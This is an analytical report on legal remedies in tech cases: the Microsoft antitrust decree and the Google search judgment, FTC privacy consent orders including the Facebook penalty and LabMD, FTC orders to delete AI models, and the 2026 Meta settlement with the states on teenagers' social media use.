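All seven participating judges of the appeals court decided the next appeal, *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), together. They read the 1998 ruling as interpreting the decree, not as settling what antitrust law required. Judges ordinarily condemn some tying without asking whether it did harm, and they decide whether two products are involved by asking whether customers want to buy them separately. The court thought this approach could punish useful new combinations in platform software (software on which other programs run). It ordered a "rule of reason" instead,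 under which the government must prove that the harm to competition outweighs the benefits.

That test was stricter on Microsoft than the 1998 one, because a plausible advantage was no longer enough, but it was more lenient than the ordinary rule. The courts never applied it to Microsoft, because the government dropped the tying claim in September 2001 to speed up the case.

The judges also held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly through some of the same design choices. It had left Internet Explorer off the list of programs that users could remove, and it had mixed browser code with Windows code so that deleting the browser's files would damage Windows. Microsoft had offered no good justification for either choice. It had won the earlier case on the word "integrated," but that word did not protect it in this one.

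The proviso may have harmed the public even though the contempt case took only about eight months and the government sued again without waiting for the result. Internet Explorer was overtaking Netscape during those months, and a clearer ban on bundling could have stopped Microsoft in 1997. The final ruling on liability came almost four years after the contempt motion, by which time Netscape was no longer an independent business.

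### The 2002 Microsoft judgment

The appeals court cancelled the break-up order and sent the case to a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly. The Justice Department and nine states settled with Microsoft in November 2001. Nine other states and the District of Columbia thought the deal too weak and asked the judge for tougher terms. After a further hearing, she approved the settlement and gave the holdouts a very similar judgment in November 2002. It had five main parts:

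- **Computer makers.** Microsoft could not punish a maker for installing or promoting rival software, and had to give the largest makers uniform licence terms.
- **Middleware.** Makers and users could hide the icons of Microsoft's browser, email program, media player and instant messenger, and choose a rival's product as the default. Middleware is software that sits between the operating system and other programs.
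- **Interfaces.** Microsoft had to publish the commands through which its own middleware called on Windows, so that rivals' middleware could use them too.
- **Protocols.** It had to license, on reasonable terms, the rules by which Windows computers exchange information with Microsoft's servers.
- **Supervision.** Three technical experts, paid by Microsoft, could inspect its source code and interview its staff.

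The settlement did not require Microsoft to remove Internet Explorer from Windows, and it let the company determine "in its sole discretion" which code made up Windows. The "integrated products" proviso had also left that decision to Microsoft seven years earlier, but its wording was less clear.

The judgment was due to expire in November 2007, but it lasted until 12 May 2011. Nearly all the delay came from the protocol licences. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to extend the protocol terms by at least two years because the technical documents were still inadequate. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other terms to November 2009 at the request of several states, although both Microsoft and the Justice Department thought this unnecessary. She reasoned that the parts of the judgment were meant to work together, and that competitors had not yet benefited from usable protocols. Microsoft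 and the plaintiffs agreed to the last extension in 2009.

### How the protocol licences worked in practice

The protocol term was meant to preserve a competitive threat to Windows. If a company's staff could use programs on another firm's servers as easily as programs on Microsoft's, they would depend less on Windows. To write such programs, developers needed to know exactly what a Windows computer sent to a server and what response it required.

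The legal scholars William Page and Seldon Childers examined the programme in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* (2007). Microsoft had never written complete descriptions of its protocols for outsiders. Its engineers had built them over many years, and much of the knowledge about them was in the code. The judgment's requirement that Microsoft "make available" its protocols therefore led to an enormous documentation project. Page and Childers judged the project very costly for what it achieved and advised courts to be cautious about similar remedies.

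The wording was again part of the problem, because the judgment did not state how complete the documents had to be or how anyone would know when they were finished. The technical committee tested the documents by writing its own software from them and reporting each gap or error. Microsoft abandoned its first attempt in 2006 and began rewriting the documents, with hundreds of employees on the task. In a second article, *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case* (2009), Page and Childers questioned the heavy reliance on counts of unresolved problems to measure compliance.

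Such counts can mislead. If testers find 300 new errors in a month and Microsoft fixes 250, the list grows by 50 even though the documents have improved, so more thorough testing makes Microsoft look less compliant. A better measure would be whether a competent developer could build a working product from the documents. But only a few dozen companies ever took a licence, and fewer sold anything based on one, so there was little experience to judge by.

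The lack of licensees has several possible explanations. The documents may have been too poor to use. Developers may have found other ways to connect to Windows, as the volunteers behind the free program Samba did by studying network traffic. Or few companies may have wanted to compete with Microsoft in this way. Page and Childers's criticism is strongest if the last explanation is right, because better drafting would not have helped then.

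In February 2008 Microsoft put about 30,000 pages of the documents online free of charge. By then the European Commission had also ordered it to disclose similar information and had fined it heavily for delay. The US judgment probably contributed to the release, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the European pressure.

### Did the decree make room for Google?

Supporters of antitrust enforcement often claim that the Microsoft case allowed Google and other internet companies to grow. In 2002 nearly everyone reached the web through Internet Explorer. Microsoft could have sent users to its own search engine, made Google work badly in the browser, or threatened computer makers that installed Google's software. Supporters argue that the judgment and the presence of outside experts at Microsoft discouraged the company from doing any of this.

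Some events support the claim. Dell agreed in 2006 to ship computers with Google's search software, and the judgment's ban on retaliation would have protected Dell. Google also used the judgment directly when it complained that the desktop search tool in Windows Vista slowed down rival tools. Several states took up the complaint, and in June 2007 Microsoft agreed to let users and computer makers choose a different default for desktop search.

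Other evidence weakens the case that the judgment against Microsoft enabled Google's rise. Google was founded in 1998 and was growing fast before the judgment took effect. Its servers ran Linux, so it did not need Microsoft's protocols. When Google objected to the search box in a new version of Internet Explorer in 2006, the Justice Department found no problem, because users could easily change the default. Internet Explorer's share of browser use peaked around 2003, after the judgment, and later fell as users moved to rivals, including Firefox, a free browser that improved while Microsoft neglected its own. The judgment did not cover smartphones, where Google became dominant.

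The claim also combines several causes. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted Microsoft, which would otherwise have won the phone software market that Google's Android took. If he was right, the lawsuit helped Google, and a trial without a decree might have helped it just as much. The 2001 ruling alone could also have made Microsoft cautious, since any private plaintiff could cite it.

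Better evidence would come from three places. Microsoft's internal records could show plans against Google that managers dropped because of the judgment. Contracts with computer makers could show whether the terms on rival search software changed after 2002 and again after 2011. Economists could also compare the kinds of software the judgment named, such as browsers and media players, with kinds it left out, to see where new competitors gained more. This comparison would be weaker than the Bell study because it would cover a handful of software markets instead of thousands of patents, and because the plaintiffs picked the named markets out of concern about Microsoft's conduct there.

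The judgment probably gave Google some protection on personal computers, but its role in Google's rise was likely small compared with better search results, free software and the arrival of smartphones.

### A court-imposed contrast: Google search

Google later became the defendant in a very similar case. The Justice Department and a group of states sued it in 2020 for paying to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers. Those payments came to more than $26bn a year. In August 2024, after a trial, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and limited its conduct instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains. The U.S. District Court for the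 District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the limits.

| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Settlement, plus a ruling for the states that held out | Ruling after two trials |
| Length | Five years, extended to eight and a half | Six years, with a right to seek at least four more if Google is later found to have breached it |
| What rivals receive | Interfaces and protocols | Search data, and search results and advertisements under five-year licences |
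| Technical experts | Three; plaintiffs could not use their findings in court | Five; the court may use their reports as evidence |

Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but its contracts can last only one year. It cannot make the payment for one placement depend on getting another. Competitors that meet security standards and show a plan to compete can get part of Google's web index and some data on how people use its search engine. They can also show Google's results as their own for up to 40% of their US searches in the first year and a falling share after that.

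The judgment treats generative AI both as something Google might bundle and as a source of competition. Google cannot make phone makers install its Gemini assistant to get its app store, or pay them to refuse a rival's chatbot. AI companies that plan to compete in search can apply for Google's search data and results. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* reports that Mehta conceded this required him to "gaze into a crystal ball".

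He thought a ban on default payments might restore competition but feared it would hurt browser makers and phone companies that rely on the money. He was also more willing to allow the payments because AI companies had more money to compete with Google than older search engines did. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

The drafters of the Google judgment could not avoid the problem that "integrated products" had caused in the Microsoft decree, but they handled it better. The judgment defines a generative AI product as one whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. Google could argue that an AI agent that mainly books travel or writes code falls outside that definition. If it does, the judge can consult hundreds of pages of findings on why he wrote the rule, whereas the judges in 1998 had to guess what two negotiating teams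 had intended.

Google says that the data-sharing terms should not extend to AI companies because its liability trial did not concern AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) replies that Google itself proposed applying the contract limits to AI products. It also cites the Microsoft case, in which Kollar-Kotelly extended disclosure to server software that had played no part in the finding of liability. Massachusetts, the last state still litigating, appealed, and the appeals court upheld her in 2004. Mehta also applied a principle from her ruling for the states that refused to settle, that a harsher remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. If every state had settled in 2001, neither her ruling nor the appeals court's would exist in that form.

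Even a judgment that explains its reasons is slow to put into practice. The Justice Department told the court on 30 July 2026 that the parties were still negotiating which jobs the technical experts could take after their service. Google has complained that the enforcers want measures that go beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

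Both sides have appealed. Google wants the entire monopoly finding overturned, and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The government no longer seeks a sale of Chrome, but it wants a ban on default payments. It argues that a judge must first ensure that a remedy restores competition, and may consider harm to other companies only when choosing between remedies that would do so. It also warns that Google could use its monopoly profits to hold off AI competitors before the ban can be reconsidered.

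The DOJ and Google jointly asked the appeals court to prioritize the search appeal so that it could hear argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled the argument when the government filed its final brief on 21 October.

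## How repeated privacy orders became working rules

Unlike Judge Mehta's ruling against Google, most American rules on online privacy developed without a trial or a judge's written reasons. Congress has passed laws on particular kinds of data, such as health records and children's data, but never a general privacy law. For everything else, companies look to the orders that the FTC has negotiated with one firm at a time since the late 1990s.

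### From complaint to twenty-year order

The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In a typical early privacy case, the FTC alleged that a company had deceived people by breaking a promise in its own privacy policy. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, describe how such a case runs:

1. FTC staff investigate, usually in private and often after a press report or a consumer's complaint.
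2. They draft a complaint and a proposed order, which the company signs without admitting that it did anything wrong.
3. The order forbids the conduct described in the complaint. Many orders also require a privacy programme, in which the company puts someone in charge, looks for privacy risks and trains its staff.
4. An outside professional, hired by the company, assesses the programme every two years.
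5. If the company breaks the order, the government can sue for civil penalties.

Of the 154 complaints that Solove and Hartzog reviewed, only six lacked a settlement. More than half of the orders had 20-year terms. In over fifteen years of enforcement, only one of the cases produced a judicial opinion.

Like other defendants who settle, most companies sign because they expect fighting to cost more. Suppose an order would cost a company $20m over the order's life, litigation would cost $10m, and the company has a 70% chance of losing and getting the same order. Fighting would cost it $24m on average, so it signs. At those odds it would sign any order that cost less than about $33m. If its chance of losing fell to 50%, the limit would drop to $20m. The Supreme Court may have lowered companies' chances of losing in 2024, when it ended the rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable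 reading of an unclear statute.

The first order often costs a company little because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless another law provides for penalties, as the children's privacy statute does. For decades the agency also asked federal courts to make companies repay consumers, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the provision it relied on did not allow this.

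Once a company has signed a consent order, the same conduct can bring far larger penalties. A company that misleads a million users for the first time may owe nothing, but if it does so while under an order, and a court counts each user as a separate violation at a maximum of $50,000, its theoretical exposure is $50bn. No judge is likely to award that much, but the figure strengthens the FTC's position in the next negotiation.

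### Google and Twitter

In 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, and some users found that it had revealed whom they emailed most. The FTC's 2011 order against Google was the first to require a comprehensive privacy programme. In 2012 Google paid $22.5m to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The sum was a record for an FTC privacy case, but it equalled about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue of $37.9bn.

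Solove and Hartzog note that the FTC's Facebook order repeats the Google order's language on the privacy programme, and that the social networks MySpace and Path accepted similar programmes. Each new company could see what the agency had already accepted from others, and FTC staff had little reason to draft from scratch.

Twitter signed an FTC order in 2011 after hackers gained administrative control of its systems. In 2022 it paid $150m for targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that it had asked users for to secure their accounts. Facebook had done much the same with phone numbers. Without the 2011 order, the FTC could still have called Twitter's conduct deceptive, but it would have had no obvious way to fine the company.

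### Facebook and the $5bn penalty

In its first case against Facebook, the FTC accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. It also alleged that photos and videos stayed accessible after users deleted their accounts. The 2012 order required Facebook to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices and to run a privacy programme.

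In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Most had never used the quiz app that collected it, but their friends had. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), the government alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data and about what third parties could see, and by failing to run a reasonable privacy programme. Facebook had also been more lenient with app developers who brought it a lot of revenue.

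Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5bn, more than 200 times Google's penalty and about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. It also accepted a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020 and required it to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, supervise outside apps more closely and report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. In return, the government released claims that Facebook or its executives had broken the 2012 order before June 2019. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the terms were too weak.

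Laroia and Slaiman (2026), in *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds*, agree with the dissenters, noting that Facebook's share price rose after the announcement and that the settlement left its data-harvesting business intact. The share price is weak evidence, since Facebook had told investors months earlier to expect a penalty of up to $5bn. The second point is stronger, because Facebook had to document its decisions about data but could still collect and profit from most of the same data.

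New Mexico, which went to trial, has since won much more. In October 2026 a judge there ordered Meta, as Facebook is now called, to pay $25bn for misleading the public about privacy, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). An appeals court could still reduce or overturn the award. The states that settled with Meta in 2026 released their Cambridge Analytica claims.

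### Who can tighten Meta's order?

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the 2020 order. It alleged that Meta's privacy programme was inadequate, that some apps had kept receiving user data after Meta said they would not, and that children using its Messenger Kids service could talk to people their parents had not approved. The proposal would bar Meta from making money from data it collected from minors, and from launching a new product until an outside assessor had confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps.

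The commissioners voted 3–0 for the proposal, but one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the rule on minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier violations or the existing order, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*. That connection would have mattered less if Meta had consented to the rule. Meta (2024) argued that the FTC had already used the settlement to get terms it could not have won in litigation.

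Since then, the dispute has been over who may change the order. The 2019 settlement had two parts because the FTC needed a federal court to impose the $5bn penalty. Judge Timothy Kelly signed a short order covering the penalty, with the new privacy terms attached as "Attachment A". Four days later the FTC issued the attachment as its own order.

Meta argued that the FTC could not rewrite the privacy terms because they were part of the court's order. Judge Kelly held in November 2023 that the terms were the FTC's order and that he had no power over it. The D.C. Circuit reversed him in *United States v. Facebook, Inc.* (2025). The appeals judges found that the documents supported both readings. The privacy terms were in an attachment with the FTC's name and docket number on it, but the court's order described itself as providing injunctive relief and contained almost none without the attachment.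 The judges resolved the ambiguity by relying on Kelly's 2020 opinion, in which he treated the privacy terms as part of what he was ordering.

That ruling gave Kelly jurisdiction but did not decide whether the FTC may change the terms. Meta renewed its request for an injunction in 2026, arguing that an agency "may not modify a final judgment entered by an Article III court" (an ordinary federal court) (MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*). The government replied in April that Meta knew when it settled that the law lets the Commission modify its own orders, subject to review by an appeals court (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026)). In November a lawyer for Meta was still arguing to a federal judge that only his court could oversee the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

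By going to court for a record penalty against Facebook, the FTC may have given up its power to revise the privacy rules that came with it. This matters because the FTC's public-interest standard for changing its own orders is much easier to meet than the *Rufo* test, which a court would probably apply. The 2012 order was easier to reopen because Facebook had expressly agreed that the FTC could modify it like any other order.

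Even a victory would give the FTC only new terms. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson agreed that the Commission can modify consent orders but stressed that only a court can force a company to obey one or make it pay for a breach. Judges can also stop the FTC from loosening a decree. In September 2026, one refused a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier decree against TikTok (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026)). Meta still operates under the 2020 terms, more than three and a half years after the FTC made its proposal.

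### What the outside assessors found

The FTC has too few staff to inspect every company under an order, so it depends heavily on the outside assessments. The early ones gave reason to doubt their reliability. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that its controls were working effectively, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data.

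In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a lawyer and fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, examined the "assessments" that the orders required. Many people took these to be audits, in which the examiner tests whether a company's privacy controls work. Gray found that assessors could instead rely on what the company's managers told them about the controls. The company also chose and paid the assessor, and helped determine which controls the assessor measured. Gray worked from public copies of the assessments that the FTC had heavily redacted, so she could not show how often assessors had missed serious problems.

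The FTC rewrote the requirement in Facebook's 2020 order so that the agency had to approve the assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on managers' assurances. The first assessment under that order covered the six months to April 2021 and found gaps and weaknesses that, according to the FTC, together posed substantial risks to the public. Meta disputes the agency's account of the facts. The tougher assessment is a more likely explanation for the findings than a decline in Meta's privacy programme, because the company had just spent heavily on privacy. The FTC used the findings to support its 2023 proposal.

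Stricter assessments can also cause disputes. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, asked a court to end its FTC order, claiming that the agency's staff had pressed the company's assessor, Ernst & Young, to find fault. The government denied this, and the judge refused to end the order.

### A common law without judges?

Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's privacy orders work much like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. The agency publishes each complaint and order, and rarely departs far from earlier ones. Privacy lawyers study the orders as they would court rulings and use them to advise clients. Chris Wolf, who led the privacy practice at a large law firm, told Solove and Hartzog that he read every new order as soon as it came out. Many states also look to the FTC's interpretations when they enforce their own consumer laws.

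In Solove and Hartzog's account, the FTC's orders began by holding companies to their own promises, then moved towards general standards for things like data security, and their requirements became more specific over time. Solove and Hartzog considered this a reasonable way for an agency with few alternatives to make law. Congress had made the FTC's ordinary rulemaking procedure so slow that by 2010 the agency had not started a rule under it for 32 years.

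Gus Hurwitz replied in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016) that comparing FTC settlements to common law leaves out what makes common law legitimate. A judge hears both sides, does not choose the cases, and has to justify the result to higher courts. In an FTC settlement, the same agency picks the target, states the legal theory and accepts the outcome. Nothing binds the agency to follow that theory next time, and a company that never signed has had no chance to contest it.

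Judge Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, had made a related argument about competition cases in *Antitrust Settlements: The Culture of Consent* (2013). They argued that when agencies settle nearly every case, they can obtain terms that a court would not order, and later officials may treat those terms as normal. Courts then have fewer chances to correct a mistaken theory. In *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, Rybnicek and Wright (2014) argued that a century of case-by-case enforcement had failed to define unfair competition, and asked for formal guidelines. The Mercatus Center's *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* instead urged the FTC to move closer to a true common-law method.

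Part of the disagreement is about what lawyers learn from an order. Wolf distinguished the complaint, which describes conduct that the FTC thinks is illegal, from the order, which may require what the agency considers best practice. A careful lawyer can make that distinction, but a company that copies an order's whole privacy programme adopts terms that another firm accepted for its own reasons.

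The FTC's choice of cases also limits what companies can learn from the orders. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring a close case. That is fair to companies, but close cases show where the line is. A well-run company can learn little about how much security is enough from even a hundred settlements with companies that had no real defence.

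Lawyers do use the orders as Solove and Hartzog describe, but Hurwitz is right that this does not give the orders the authority of court decisions. A federal appeals court took a similar view in 2015, in the FTC's case against the hotel group Wyndham over three data breaches. It held that the agency could treat poor data security as unfair, but agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were "of little use" for working out what the law required. It found the FTC's complaints more helpful.

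### LabMD: a company that refused to settle

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a document with personal information on about 9,300 patients. The FTC filed a complaint in 2013, and LabMD refused to sign an order.

LabMD won before the FTC's administrative judge, who dismissed the case in 2015 because the staff had not shown that the data exposure was likely to cause substantial harm. The commissioners reversed him and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonable" security programme, according to *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018) by Ropes & Gray, which represented LabMD in its appeal.

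In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit cancelled the FTC's order against LabMD. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the company's poor security had been unfair. They objected that the order required LabMD to replace its whole security programme and meet what they called "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", without telling it to stop any particular practice.

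The court illustrated the problem with a hypothetical dispute in which the FTC claims that LabMD broke the order by leaving out some security measure. The agency's expert testifies that a reasonable programme would include the measure, and LabMD's expert disagrees. Because the order does not mention the measure, a judge cannot find clear and convincing evidence of a breach. If the judge adds it to the order and the same dispute arises over another measure, the court ends up running LabMD's security on the FTC's behalf.

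The decision is good evidence for Hurwitz's argument. The FTC had put similar language into settlements for years, and an appeals court rejected it the first time a company contested it. The ruling may also have weakened the case against Facebook a year later. One of the three alleged breaches was that Facebook's privacy programme had not been "reasonably designed", wording that is hard to distinguish from that in LabMD's order. Unlike LabMD, Facebook had consented to its order, but it could still have argued that the term was too vague for a court to enforce. Facebook settled, so no judge decided the point.

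However, the court left the FTC's underlying theory alone, and the agency quickly repaired its orders. In January 2020 it announced that its new data security orders would be more specific than the template it had used for years, partly because of *LabMD*. The new orders listed measures such as encryption, yearly staff training and limits on who could see data, and required assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions.

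Winning did little for LabMD, which had stopped testing samples in 2014. A company that still had customers would have found it harder to spend five years in public litigation over a leak of patient records. ROSS, whose case led to a ruling on AI training, also had very little business left to protect.

### Deleting models

The FTC has since used settlements to develop a remedy that matters directly to AI companies. A company that obtained or used data wrongly must delete the data and any model or algorithm built from it. The Commission first ordered this in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt and did not defend itself. It then wrote similar terms into a series of settlements.

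| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | The photo app misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, and face recognition models trained on users' photos |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected children's data without their parents' permission | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
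| Ring, 2023 | Staff and contractors watched customers' private home videos | Videos it had reviewed unlawfully, and models derived from them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition in shops wrongly flagged customers as likely thieves | Customers' images, and models derived from them |

The reason for the remedy changed between the first case and the last. Everalbum had obtained the data for its models by deception, so letting it keep the models would have let it profit from the deception. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC objected mainly to the retailer's use of face recognition without testing the system's accuracy or training staff to handle mistakes. The settlement also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC said Rite Aid had broken an existing 2010 order over its careless handling of customer data.

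Everalbum had to destroy models developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric data. If a company spent $50m training a model on 100 million photos and had obtained 1% of them wrongly, deleting those photos would cost almost nothing. Replacing the model would cost another $50m, plus the income lost during retraining. The cost of such an order therefore depends on the value of the model and has little to do with how much of the data was wrongly obtained. This is a strong deterrent, but it may be out of proportion to a small violation.

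None of these companies asked a court to rule on the remedy. Everalbum had already closed its photo app, and Rite Aid was in bankruptcy. Ring belongs to Amazon and could have afforded to fight, but ending the case was probably worth more to it than keeping the models derived from the videos. So nobody has settled whether the power to make companies "cease and desist" from a practice includes the power to make them destroy a product. A company could not rely much on *LabMD*, because an order to delete a named model is clear.

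The developer of a large general-purpose model would have far more reason to object. Such a company may be willing to accept terms like those of the Bartz settlement, in which Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated files but did not have to delete any models.

The FTC was still using the remedy in January 2025, when it finalized an order requiring Gravy Analytics, which sold data on people's movements, to delete old location data and products built from it, with exceptions such as data it had anonymized. The agency has since become more lenient on AI in some cases, as when it set aside its order against Rytr. But it is still pursuing its case against Meta, which could end with a ban on using minors' data to train AI (Yuan and Swift, 2026, *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening*). Such a ban would apply before a model is trained, when the company has much less to lose.

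## How one settlement reaches other companies: Meta and the states in 2026

An FTC order binds only the company that signs it, and rivals copy its terms only if they want to. In August 2026, state attorneys general signed a consent judgment with Meta that tried to influence Meta's rivals as well. Under the judgment, the conduct of TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat affects how much Meta pays and how strictly it must limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram.

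### The case and the deal

Nearly every attorney general in the country joined an investigation of social media companies that began in 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. Many of them then sued Meta, most in one federal lawsuit and others separately. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, sorts the federal claims into three groups. The states alleged that Meta had misled the public about the risks of its platforms, built features that induced compulsive use by minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission, which federal law forbids. Meta denied the allegations.

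In June 2026 the court refused to rule for Meta without a trial, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers opened a trial in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, as a test for the other states, and sought about $200bn in penalties. Meta settled in the second week of the trial.

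The deal of 26 August covered 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The federal lawsuit had involved only 33 states, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), so the settlement included states that had sued elsewhere or not at all. The judge entered the consent judgment the same day, the Daily Journal reported, so outsiders had no time to comment. The Tunney Act's notice period covers only federal antitrust decrees.

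### What Meta must do

Most of the terms last ten years. The main duties towards users under 18 are these:

- Meta must limit them to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and block both apps between midnight and 6am. Only a parent can lift these limits, and neither applies to direct messages.
- It must mute most notifications overnight and during school hours.
- It must hide the number of likes on posts and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
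- It must offer a feed that its recommendation system has not personalised.
- It must get better at finding children under 13, whom it has to remove, and teenagers who claim to be adults.
- It must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

The judgment also forbids misleading statements about safety, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

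*Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026) records three experts discussing the terms the day after the announcement. One of them, Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, thought the main omission was the algorithm that chooses what users see. Meta has to tell teenagers every 90 days that they can switch to a chronological feed, but the personalised feed stays on by default. Cooper said documents from the lawsuits show that very few people change such settings. The judgment therefore limits how long a teenager spends with the feed but does little about its contents. Cooper also pointed out that Meta had offered a chronological feed in the European Union for two years, yet got four months to provide one in the United States.

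The duties also depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta builds the systems that identify teenagers and has a commercial interest in the result. A 15-year-old whom Meta takes for an adult gets none of the protections. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worries that checking for teenagers will mean invasive checks on everyone. Better detection would address the first objection but probably make the checks more invasive.

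### The auditor

An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years and report to the states. A rotating committee of six attorneys general's offices oversees the work and had to agree on a work plan with the auditor in the first 90 days. California expects the auditor to have wide access to information and to be able to raise concerns with the attorneys general. This improves on the early FTC assessments, in which the assessor could rely on what managers said.

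However, the auditor's job is to check whether Meta has done what it promised. Cooper also wanted measures of harm, such as whether teenagers sleep better or find it easier to concentrate. In her view, the judgment lets the committee add these to the work plan, but it doesn't require them. If the committee leaves them out, the auditor could report perfect compliance for five years without anyone learning whether the time limits helped.

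Meetali Jain, a lawyer who brings cases against AI companies, told Hendrix that the audit reports would not be public. Matthew Lawrence, a legal scholar, doubted that six busy offices could question the auditor properly. He cited a 1994 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The Conference warned that self-regulation often lets companies capture their regulators, and advised using it only where the agency has enough expertise to audit it. Lawrence would have preferred an agency with about a hundred staff.

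The auditor also leaves halfway through the ten years. After that, the attorneys general will have to find breaches themselves. Meta has announced an independent foundation that would give researchers data on consenting users, but the judgment does not mention one, so the states could not use the judgment to enforce that promise.

### What Meta pays

The judgment divides the money into a part that Meta owes in any event and a part that depends on its rivals.

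| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments of about $1.17bn | $11.7bn |
| Claims over Cambridge Analytica | $459m |
| The states' costs | $75m |
| Total that Meta must pay | $12.2bn |
| Ten contingent instalments of about $0.50bn | $5.0bn |
| Most that Meta can owe | $17.2bn |

Meta (2026) put its total at about $18bn because it included a separate settlement of more than $1bn that Texas announced the same day. Meta counted $12.7bn of the total as guaranteed and $5.3bn as contingent. The contingent figure is higher than the one in the judgment, presumably because part of the Texas money is also contingent.

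The first guaranteed instalment was due by 26 September 2026, and the rest are due each January from 2027, according to PPC Land. Because the payments are spread over a decade, the guaranteed ones, including those to Texas, are worth roughly $10bn to $11bn today at 5% interest. Meta told investors to expect a charge of about $10bn, which suggests that it does not think it will have to pay the contingent part, although it may have set some money aside earlier.

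Tax deductions reduce the cost further. The states must classify at least half of what they receive as restitution and remediation, which a company can deduct from its taxable profit. At the 21% federal rate, deducting half of $12.2bn would save Meta about $1.3bn.

The Center for Digital Democracy calculated that $1.7bn a year is roughly ten days of Meta's profit, so the payments won't force Meta to change its business. But payments that rose with profits would have created the problem that the tobacco states have. Because the payments are fixed, the states lose nothing if teenagers leave Instagram. They are also freer than the opioid states in how they use the money, because the judgment lists suitable purposes, such as a suicide crisis line, without requiring them. Lawrence was disappointed by this and recalled that tobacco money had gone to projects like police gymnasiums.

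### Industry-wide adoption

The judgment's most unusual part, headed "Industry-Wide Adoption", sets the conditions for the contingent money and for stricter limits on teenagers. It works in steps:

1. It names the rivals that matter: TikTok, YouTube and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Meta's announcement and Calvert's summary mention only TikTok and YouTube.
2. Each rival must come under duties like Meta's on daily time limits, the night block and checks on age. Cooper read the judgment as also requiring an auditor.
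3. A rival does not have to volunteer. Cooper thought that a court could impose the duties, or that a law passed by a single state could.
4. A new app that grows large enough has to come under the duties as well, or adoption is no longer industry-wide. Hendrix recalled the threshold as more than five million users spending about half an hour a day on the app for about four months.
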